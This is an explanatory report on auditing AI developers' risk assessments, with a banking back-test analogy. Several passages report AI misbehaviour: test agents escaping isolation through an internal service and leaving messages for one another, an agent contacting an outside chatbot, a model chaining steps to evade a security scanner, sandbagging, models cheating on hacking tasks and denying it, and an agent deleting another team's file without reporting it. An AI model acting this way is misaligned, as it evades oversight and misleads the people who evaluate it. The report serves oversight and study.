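### Eight stages of an examination

An examiner needs to answer the six questions, but in practice it is easier to follow the order the developer worked in.

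| Stage | Evidence to request | Good work | Signs of weak work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | The full list, including rejected threats and the reasons | People outside the team look for gaps, and incidents lead to additions | The list never changes, or leaves out a threat because no test exists |
| Designing tests | The reasoning that links each threat to particular tasks, the tasks themselves and human experts' scores on them | Each task matches something an attacker or a misbehaving model would have to do | Staff picked a familiar benchmark and then found a threat to fit it |
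| Elicitation | Test settings, raw logs, budgets and the exact version of the model | Evaluators work as hard as a determined attacker would, and read the failed attempts | One attempt per task, poor tools, or a version that refuses to try |
| Setting thresholds | Every past version with its date, and the test results staff had by then | Staff set the threshold before the tests and leave a margin | The threshold became higher or vaguer as a model approached it |
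| Testing safeguards | Reports of successful attacks, the fixes and the repeat tests | Skilled attackers can adapt to what they learn | A list of safeguards with no failure rates |
| Stating uncertainty | The range behind each headline figure, and earlier drafts of the summary | Decision makers see the range and the main reason for doubt | The summary is more confident than the analysis |
| Handling objections | A log of objections and their outcomes, and interviews with people who were overruled | Some objections changed a test, a safeguard or a date | Nobody objected, or the person who approves a release also leads the challenge to it |
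| Monitoring | The share of activity covered, the number of alerts and the response times | Staff test the monitoring with planted misbehaviour | Alerts that nobody reads, or exemptions for internal use |

### Which threats made the list

Developers mostly watch for the same few threats. Nine of the twelve developers in the study by Stelling and colleagues covered two to four areas, usually from among hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Most gave no reason for leaving out other areas. Nine scored zero for committing to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored 10 percent or less.

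Examiners should look closely at a developer's reasons for leaving out a threat. OpenAI and Meta both require a risk to meet several criteria before they include it, and one is that the risk can be measured. This is convenient for whoever writes the tests, but a threat that nobody yet knows how to measure can be just as dangerous. Cohere left out the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, saying that studies of it were methodologically immature. An examiner could accept either decision for a year or so, as long as someone was assigned to develop the missing test.

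Threats can also move from one list to another. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's 2025 decision to handle persuasion outside that framework, through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI also put several other dangers into a research category because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The examiner should find out who now assesses each threat that moved and whether that person could delay a release.

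A framework's scope can also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European laws, covers models the company has released. For the risk that a model gets round oversight, it also covers models used internally "in some cases", and an examiner would want to know which ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an internal test of hacking ability, so a list of only the threats that arise after release would not have covered it.

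### From a threat to a test

A threat like "helps criminals hack companies" is too vague to test. Staff have to break it into the steps an attacker would take, decide which steps are hard for people today, and write tasks that show whether the model makes those steps easier. Meta's framework, one of the better ones on this point, describes a scenario in which a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. It then names an ability that would make this possible: solving complex "capture the flag" challenges as well as a professional. In these challenges, hackers look for text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.

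An examiner would question whether scores on capture-the-flag challenges show what a model could do in a real attack. Each challenge has a planted solution, which a real network may not have. A real attack also requires the model to avoid detection, and many exercises don't. A high score is good reason to worry, though a low one may only mean that the model is bad at puzzles. The developer should have written down which steps of the scenario no task covers.

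xAI's framework sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best published example of its kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and another developer, Magic, rely far more than most on numerical benchmarks. A number makes it easy to see whether a model has crossed a line. The examiner still has to ask why that benchmark, and that number, should correspond to a real increase in danger.

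Tests of a model's behaviour need different material from tests of its abilities. Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI replays records of real programming work to see how the model behaves in the same situations. Such a test may be harder for a model to recognise than an artificial one, and OpenAI should be able to show the examiner whether this is true.

### How hard the evaluators tried

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators did not elicit it. Only five of the twelve frameworks failed to mention elicitation, and OpenAI's scored 90 percent for describing several methods. But a description of methods does not show how much time and money the evaluators spent on a particular model.

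The right amount of testing effort depends on the threat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) defines the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability as what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a test with poor tools would not measure it. Groups of models can also do things that a single copy cannot. To explain why research needs strict controls, OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics. A test in which one copy works alone for half an hour is weak evidence of what a system of that size can do.

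Evaluators also have to consider that a model may score below its actual ability. One check is to train a copy briefly on similar tasks. If the copy's score jumps, the original probably had the ability already.

Test results go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people build better tools around it. For this reason, Microsoft promises in its framework to run a new evaluation at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, promised one every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers had made almost no commitment about how often they would test.

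### An invented case: 38 percent or 61 percent

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks. Under its framework, a model that solves 50 percent or more is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards before release. The new model solves 38. The evaluators report this score with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 48 percent and conclude that the risk is low. The head of safety signs the report.

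The examiner reads the framework, in which the developer promises "rigorous elicitation", and the report, and finds no problems in either. The examiner then asks question 5 in the table of six: did the evaluators have enough time, computing power, tools and skill? To answer, the developer must hand over the test settings and the raw logs. These show that the model had one attempt at each task, 30 minutes to finish and none of the software that professional hackers normally use.

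The examiner reads the logs of 20 of the 62 failures. In nine of them, the model had found the flaw in the system but then ran out of time or lacked a tool it needed. If those 20 are typical, about 28 of the 62 failures came from the test setup. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it justifies repeating the test.

The developer runs the tasks again with proper tools, a longer time limit and five attempts at each. The model solves 47 percent of them on the first attempt and 61 percent in at least one of the five.

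The developer objects that any model does better with five attempts, and that it chose the 50 percent threshold with one attempt in mind. The objection is reasonable, but the right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can easily try again and knows at once when an attack has worked, so even five attempts may be too few. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might spend weeks on each attempt and be unable to tell a good protocol from a bad one, so a score from a single attempt would be more informative. For hacking, the developer should either count repeated attempts or explain why 50 percent on one attempt was a safe threshold.

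The developer could not have worked out the new score from the old one without running the test. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved 47 percent on the first attempt would solve 1 − 0.53⁵, or about 96 percent, within five attempts. The real figure is much lower because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never.

Reviewers who read only the documents would have passed this assessment. The developer had committed to elicitation in its framework, the report described a test, the score was below the threshold and the right person had signed. The confidence interval was correct, but it accounted only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for missing tools. The flaw also affects every earlier model that the developer tested with the same settings, so the finding should cover those models too.

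### Whether the thresholds moved

Banks estimate a country's risk with a rating and separately decide how much risk to take by setting a limit on lending there. The Federal Reserve accepts that business opportunities may influence the limit, which the bank's board approves at least once a year. AI developers often use a single threshold both to estimate where danger begins and to set how much the company will tolerate. If the threshold rises, the examiner should ask whether staff learned something new about the danger or management decided to accept more of it. Either reason can be legitimate, but the two require different evidence and approval from different people.

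Developers have often changed their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the 306 changes that meaningfully altered an existing commitment, 75 percent weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of the changes from the company's account of the revision. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of the meaningful changes. About half of those were covered only by a general theme, such as a note that requirements had become less prescriptive. Changes that weakened a commitment were harder to find than changes that strengthened one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

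These figures have weaknesses. AI models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu independently checked it. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it. Zhu also has no comparable figure for other industries, and a weaker commitment may be a more realistic one. Even so, an examiner should compare the versions line by line. Dated copies matter because companies replaced nine files without changing the version number, and two of those replacements made meaningful changes.

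In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind had defined a dangerous ability to speed up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the rate of progress in 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates, though the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. Without a number, it is harder to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, because somebody can always argue that the acceleration is not yet substantial.

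The timing of changes to a framework can be more revealing than the framework's wording. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded its hacking thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The examiner would ask who proposed removing them, when, and what test results that person had seen.

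A developer can rewrite its safety framework as its models approach a risk threshold without weakening its commitments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the "Critical" cyber threshold. But OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run for such models, and a step that expensive is unlikely to be just for show.

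Some risk thresholds can change without anyone editing the developer's written policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all had provisions that measured risk partly against what competitors' models could do or how well competitors protected those models. If a rival released a dangerous model, the same test result could lead to a more lenient decision. The examiner should ask what the developer would have decided without the comparison.

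The distance between the threshold and the real danger also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differ in the buffers they leave between test results and thresholds. A buffer gives staff time to prepare safeguards and allows for abilities that the tests missed. In the invented case, the developer could have treated any score above 30 percent as a reason for a more thorough test.

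### Testing the safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, the risk assessment depends on the safeguards. None of the twelve frameworks sets a serious numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past the model's refusals. An examiner can still ask for the failure rates, since the people who tested the safeguards should have them.

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI combines training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. If a filter and the monitoring of accounts each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. If the same disguised requests get past both, they can miss as much as 10 percent.

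The Hugging Face incident shows how easily people can overlook a weakness that two safeguards share. OpenAI had isolated its test agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both barriers through Artifactory, an internal service from which they fetched software components. They left messages for one another in files they wrote to it, and they also reached the internet through it. For each pair of safeguards, an examiner can ask what single failure would defeat both.

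The best evidence comes from people who tried to break the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models continually try to escape from their isolated environment. These tests are easy to repeat, but the examiner should check that people also take part, since models might miss the same weaknesses every time.

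### How the assessment states uncertainty

A safeguard may be weaker than a record of no successful attacks suggests. If testers make 300 attempts to get past it and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. (With no successes in n independent attempts, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) At that rate, someone who can make thousands of attempts would soon succeed. The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the testers, but real attackers may be more skilled.

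Summaries often omit this kind of detail. For instance, the public version of Anthropic's 2026 risk report omitted how close the company's private estimate of its research speed-up came to a warning threshold. The examiner should compare the summary sentence that decision makers read with the calculation behind it. If the calculation gives a range that includes the threshold, the sentence should mention this.

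A good developer also acts before it is certain of the risk. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. By then the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. An examiner would still want to know which of the new tests led to this conclusion, and whether OpenAI had also run those tests on earlier models.

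### Who could object

Most AI developers' frameworks describe little of what a bank supervisor would call effective challenge. In the 2025 study, seven of twelve developers scored 10 percent or less for having someone to challenge management on risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated senior risk officer in any detail. That officer also approved decisions to train or release models, so it was unclear whether the officer was supposed to make those decisions or challenge them.

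Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Stelling and colleagues scored this arrangement joint highest for challenge, but gave it only 50 percent, partly because leaders can also decide without the group.

To find out whether the arrangement works in practice and not just on an organisation chart, an examiner needs the group's recommendations from the past year and a record of what the leaders did with each. If the leaders accepted every one, the group may be very persuasive, or it may have learned to recommend only what they will accept. Drafts can help to distinguish the two, because they show whether a recommendation became weaker between the first version and the last.

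Interviews are needed too, since people often raise objections informally or drop them before writing anything down. The examiner should ask several evaluators separately what would delay a release, and whether they can remember that happening. The examiner should also speak to whoever lost the last serious argument. That person's objection may have been wrong, so the aim is to learn whether anyone with authority answered it on its merits.

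Outside auditors don't necessarily judge the quality of a developer's risk assessment. Under its framework at the time, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Illinois has since passed SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation. The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. An auditor with that remit could report that a developer followed its test plan without saying whether the plan was any good.

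### Monitoring after release and inside the company

An assessment made before release contains predictions about how people will use the model and how it will behave. Monitoring should show whether these predictions are correct. Charnock and colleagues suggest examining whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether the right people review the flags.

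The last of these can fail even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose AI agents take a million actions in a week, ten of which are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless actions, staff receive about 10,000 alerts, only nine of them for harmful actions. The examiner should ask how many alerts a person or another AI system reviewed, how they chose them, and what they did next.

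An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why response times need to be broken into stages. An agent in training used a flaw in the company's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. A more relevant change is that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

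Monitors that judge one action at a time can also miss a harmful plan. In July, OpenAI described how a model working on a long task deliberately got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The company paused internal use of the model, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and turned the incidents into new tests. An examiner can check whether a developer turns incidents into tests by choosing a few past incidents and asking to see the test each one led to.

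After release, OpenAI looks for misuse across several accounts, which can reveal a person who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. An examiner might ask for cases where these findings contradicted the risk assessment made before release. A developer that has never found such a case may not be comparing its findings with its assessment.

### Reviewing a safety case

Some developers bring all this material together in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. An examiner should therefore expect gaps for now, and should be more concerned if a safety case lists none.

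The review begins with the developer's exact claim. "Releasing this model through our website, with these filters, does not significantly increase the risk of large cyberattacks" is specific enough to check, unlike "The model is safe", and it clearly doesn't cover staff who use the model without the filters. The developer should also state how much risk it considers acceptable. Most developers have not settled this. None of the twelve frameworks defined the company's risk tolerance by both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

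Next, the examiner breaks the claim into the smaller claims that support it and notes the evidence for each. It helps to ask of each smaller claim whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. The claims it could not hold without deserve most of the examiner's time. A conclusion can still hold when one of its supporting claims is doubtful. For example, METR doubted that Anthropic's models were still below that warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

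Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically use, and each tends to fail in a different place.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Where to press |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the dangerous thing | Weak elicitation, missing tasks and a model that holds back |
| Control | The safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it | Safeguards that fail together, and slow responses to alerts |
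| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt harm | Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |

In the invented hacking case, the developer relied on inability. It claimed that the model could not solve enough of the tasks to be dangerous, and the score of 61 percent removed the support for that claim. The developer can still make a case for release, but it now has to rely on control, with evidence that its filters and account monitoring would stop a capable attacker. The examiner should not accept safeguards that the developer listed as an extra precaution in the first version and never tested properly because its case didn't depend on them.

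Assumptions are easy to miss because authors often don't notice making them. A control argument may assume that the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. OpenAI tests how easily it can monitor a model during training and before release, and notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If a later model stops writing down its intentions, every case that relies on that assumption needs a new review. For each assumption, the examiner should ask what would show it to be false and who is watching for that. Across the twelve frameworks, only Google DeepMind explicitly recognised that arguments against loss of control depend on assumptions, and it did not spell them out for particular safeguards.

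Finally, someone has to make the strongest argument against the developer's case, and the people who spent months building it are badly placed to do so. An examiner can write a one-page counter-argument before reading the developer's own section on objections, then compare the two. For the hacking case, the examiner might write, "A patient attacker will use several accounts, ask for one harmless-looking step at a time, and combine the answers with a public model that has no filters." If the developer has considered this attack, it will have a test to cite. If not, the examiner can ask for one before the release, and the developer's answer will show how much the case depended on this objection not being raised.

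## Testing the assessments against results

A developer's files can show that nobody ran a test, that someone changed a threshold or that an objection went unanswered. They help much less when every step looks reasonable but the conclusion is wrong. The staff may all share a mistaken assumption, or they may make a dozen judgement calls that each slightly favour the answer the company prefers. To detect such errors, an examiner has to compare the assessment with something its writers did not control.

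Most of the evidence on how often a respectable process gives wrong answers comes from banks. *Credit risk* (2026), a chapter of the international bank rules published by the Bank for International Settlements, allows a bank to base its capital requirement on its own estimates of credit risk, with its supervisor's approval. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs for the same loans, so banks can gain by underestimating. Reviewers examined and approved the banks' models, and researchers could later compare the estimates with actual defaults and trading losses.

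### The Basel back-test

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, introduced a simple check on trading risk in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The check applies to banks that estimate, every day, a loss they should exceed on only 1 percent of days. The supervisor counts how many times in the last 250 trading days, about a year, the bank lost more than its estimate. The committee calls these days exceptions, and a correct estimate should produce two or three of them.

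| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Consequence under the 1996 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Normally none: the multiplier in the capital requirement stays at 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | The multiplier rises to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its estimate is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | The multiplier rises to 4, and the bank has to start improving its bank model immediately |

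A later version of the rules, reproduced by BIS, calls the middle zone amber and uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2, but keeps the same counts.

If each day has a probability p of being an exception, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct estimate p is 0.01, and the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent. They add up to 89.2 percent, so bad luck alone puts a correct estimate outside the green zone 10.8 percent of the time.

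Now suppose the bank's estimate really covers only 98 percent of days. With p at 0.02, the same five chances add up to 43.9 percent, which is how often the test misses this estimate. The test flags it the other 56.1 percent of the time, but the estimate lands in the red zone only 3.0 percent of the time.

If gains and losses follow a bell curve, an estimate that covers 98 percent of days is about 12 percent too low. An estimate half the correct size would produce about 31 exceptions a year and almost certainly land in the red zone. The back-test is therefore good at catching gross errors but often misses modest ones. It also raises many false alarms. If one bank in ten had the 98 percent estimate and the rest had correct ones, about 63 percent of the banks outside the green zone would have correct estimates.

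Using four years of results would make the test more reliable. Under the committee's rule for setting the zones, it would flag the 98 percent estimate about 90 percent of the time and a correct one about 8 percent of the time. But a bank changes both its portfolio and its bank model over four years, so the older results provide little evidence about the current estimate.

The committee accepted that no single cut-off would work, so it created the yellow zone and put the burden of proof there on the bank. The bank should document the reason for each exception. Markets may have moved in an unusual way, traders may have changed their positions after the bank made the estimate, or someone may have made a basic mistake, such as the committee's example of a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. Sixteen years later, JPMorgan's spreadsheet also divided by the wrong number. Examiners can use the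 count of exceptions to decide where to look, but they still need to review the process to find out what went wrong.

The penalties don't fully remove the temptation to cheat. The capital requirement is roughly the estimate times the multiplier, so a bank that halves its estimate and lands in the red zone has to hold two-thirds (0.5 × 4/3) of the capital an honest bank would. The supervisor's power to stop the bank from using its own model at all should deter it, and the committee advised supervisors to consider doing so in severe cases.

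### Estimates that supervisors had approved

In 2007, Germany began letting banks use their own estimates of credit risk to calculate their capital requirements. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under it and others under the old rules, where its estimates did not affect its capital requirements. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans from this period and concluded that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. A working-paper version by Behn and colleagues estimated that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than banks predicted, so if a bank predicted that 1.5 percent of its borrowers would default, 2 to 2.5 percent did.

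The German supervisor had approved these bank models before the banks could use them. Its reviewers could have missed the error without being careless, because an error of that size means only one or two extra defaults in a group of 200 loans, which would look like chance. The researchers could see it because they pooled loans from many banks. An examiner who sees one firm at a time, with few results, may be unable to detect a bias that is obvious across the industry.

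The banks may have recognised the extra risk, because according to an earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues, they charged higher interest on the loans they had made under the new system. A reviewer could have compared the risk estimate a bank gave its supervisor with the interest rate it charged its customer. An examiner can make a similar comparison at an AI developer. If a risk assessment describes a model as safe, but the company won't give the model access to its own source code, the examiner should ask what the people who made that decision know about the model.

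In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied trading results from large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2012. They counted exceptions, as the back-test does. A correct 99 percent estimate should produce about 0.6 a quarter. When a bank's capital fell, its exceptions rose substantially in the next quarter, and the effect was larger at banks with big trading operations and in periods of financial stress. Turbulent markets could explain this pattern without deliberate under-reporting, because they reduce banks' capital and also make honest estimates fail more often. The researchers therefore also examined a point at which the Basel penalties abruptly change how much a bank gains by under-reporting, and found further support for the view that it was deliberate.

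If they are right, an approval can soon go out of date. The people who approved a bank's model may have judged it correctly when the bank had plenty of capital and no reason to distort the figures, but they needed to check it again when that changed. For an AI developer, the change might come with a rival's release or a funding round that depends on a launch date.

Plosser and Santos tested banks' risk estimates without waiting for borrowers to default. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one company together, so each has to estimate the same company's chance of default. Each estimate might look plausible on its own, but *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) compared them and found that banks with less capital gave lower ones. Across a portfolio, the difference could be as large as one percentage point, enough to raise the typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by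 as much as a third.

This study is weaker evidence about approval than the German one. Plosser and Santos first circulated their results in 2014, the year US supervisors first let large banks use such estimates for their official capital ratios. The banks produced the low estimates during the trial period before that, even though supervisors were watching them calculate the figures.

### The same portfolio, many answers

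For a study of trading risk published in January 2013, the Basel Committee asked 15 banks to calculate the capital they would need for the same 26 hypothetical portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the results ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Part of the spread came from supervisors' decisions, such as the multipliers they had set for particular banks, but much of it came from the banks' modelling choices.

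A second exercise, published in July 2013, covered credit risk at 32 banks, which gave estimates for the same governments, banks and companies. The committee calculated that a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent might have reported anything from 8 to 12 percent, depending on whose estimates it used. For 22 of the 32 banks, the difference was no more than one percentage point. The banks agreed fairly well on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were.

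Supervisors had approved the bank models behind these answers, often after long reviews. When two approved models give €13 million and €34 million for the same thing, supervisors can tell before any loss occurs that at least one is badly wrong. The exercise can't show which one, and it could miss an error that all the banks share. But it is cheap and gives examiners a list of outlying banks to visit first.

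The European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks in 2014. In its targeted review of the banks' internal models, which ended in 2021, its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 findings. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (what they own, with each item counted in proportion to its estimated risk) by about €275 billion, or 12 percent of the total calculated with the models reviewed. At the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, that increase requires about €22 billion of extra capital.

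National supervisors had earlier approved most of these bank models, so the number of findings reflects poorly on the first reviews. It also gives some support to process review, because a second, more thorough review found a great deal that the first had missed. Part of the 12 percent came from the ECB replacing several national readings of the rules with one, so the figure does not measure how wrong the old estimates were. The ECB let the banks keep using their models, provided they fixed the problems.

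### When the outcome has never happened

A developer's risk assessment is mostly about harms with no such record. A developer might put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand when the truth is one in twenty. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 99 percent of the time if the developer were right and 60 percent of the time at the true rate, so ten years without one would be weak evidence about which figure is correct. At the true rate, it would take about 58 years for the chance of a catastrophe to reach 95 percent, and a catastrophe would expose the error only after the harm was done.

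Banks have a mild version of this problem with loans to governments and other borrowers that seldom default, and the Basel rules include separate guidance on validating risk estimates for these loans. A bank can pool its records with other banks, or count borrowers whose rating fell instead of those that defaulted. Both methods test the estimate against something more frequent than defaults among the bank's own borrowers. An examiner of AI developers can do the same using forecasts of what a model will be able to do, repeated evaluations, tests common to all developers, and incidents.

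### Forecasts written down in advance

Before a large training run, a developer's staff generally have some idea of what the new model will be able to do. The examiner can ask them to write down their predictions, each with a probability and a date, and keep a copy outside the company. Tests of the finished model then show within months whether each prediction came true.

Public statements are usually too vague to test against results. In December 2025 OpenAI was assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news item. Nine months later the company rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level above. This doesn't contradict the first statement, because "could pose" gives neither a probability nor an upper limit. A comment that Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, made to Axios in September is more telling. Chen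 said that models' abilities had "grown faster than we expected", as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. With a written forecast, an examiner could have worked out how much faster, and whether the same people had also underestimated progress the time before.

A set of forecasts is more useful than a single one. Suppose the staff make 40 forecasts of dangerous abilities and give each a 10 percent chance. About four should come true. If 12 do, the staff are underestimating progress, since luck would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. (This assumes the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about a single model seldom are.)

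A developer that wants never to look surprised can forecast danger everywhere. The examiner can discourage this with a scoring rule that penalises errors in both directions. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the staff believe the true chance is q, their expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

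which is lowest when p equals q. Staff who believe 30 percent and write 30 percent expect a penalty of 0.21. If they write 90 percent they expect 0.57.

The scoring rule can't cancel a developer's other incentives. If forecasting danger leads to early restrictions on training, a developer may choose to forecast too low and accept a poor score. Its staff can also make the results match a low forecast by testing the finished model weakly, so someone other than the forecasters should run that test.

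### Repeating a random sample

In the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements. An examiner can do the same with a developer's evaluations. If a developer ran 60 evaluations and six were badly flawed, repeating ten at random would have a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and repeating 20 would have a 92 percent chance. But if the only flawed evaluation is the one the release depends on, ten random repeats have a 17 percent chance of including it. It makes sense to repeat the decisive evaluations every time and sample from the rest.

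Rerunning the same script mostly reproduces the same mistake. A useful repeat starts from the question the evaluation was supposed to answer, lets a new team choose the tools and time limits, and includes reading what the model did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, shows how misleading a score can be. Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. In the other passes, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files.

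That means cheating produced a pass in about 15 percent of runs. The US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark. That is about a fiftyfold gap, though different models and test conditions may explain some of it. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100 percent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating.

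A score inflated by cheating overstates a model's hacking ability, which is the safer direction for an error. But it is worrying evidence about the assessment process, because staff who had read the logs would have known that the score did not mean what the report implied. The cheating is itself a risk, and a developer that records only passes and failures won't detect it.

Developers who know that an examiner will repeat some of their evaluations have a reason to take care over the ones most likely to be repeated and neglect the others. The examiner should therefore draw the sample only after the developer has submitted all its results and settings. The developer also has to keep the exact version of the model it tested, because otherwise it could blame any difference in results on an update.

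### One test for every developer

The closest counterpart to the Basel exercise would be to give every developer the same AI model, ideally with a weakness that the examiner had planted in it, and ask each for a risk assessment. The examiner could then see whose evaluators missed the weakness and whose estimates were far from everyone else's. The examiner could use an openly published model, so nobody would have to share secrets. Developers would be tempted to put their best people on the exercise and give them more time than usual, as banks presumably can with a hypothetical portfolio. To check for this, the examiner could compare the hours each developer spent on the exercise with the hours it spent assessing its last real release.

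Testers more often give every developer's models the same test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

On 1 December, the security startup Gray Swan launched a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared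 store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported.

| AI model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
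| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a TechRadar report (Cawley, 2026), argues in its headline that small-scale cheating matters because the same habit could do more damage where more is at stake. InternetUA cites some evidence for this link from Anthropic research in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

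These figures describe AI models, and they are evidence about a developer's process only when compared with what the developer expected. Suppose Google DeepMind's staff had measured a cheating rate near 60 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and management released it anyway, perhaps because it is meant for quick, cheap tasks. Then the measurement was accurate, and the examiner should ask who accepted the risk. If the staff had estimated 5 percent, their tests are poor and the examiner should doubt their other estimates too. An examiner can find out which happened by asking for the internal figure, dated before Gray Swan published its own. The range across Google DeepMind's models, from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, is another reason to ask, because it suggests that the company has no fixed limit on cheating that every model must meet before release.

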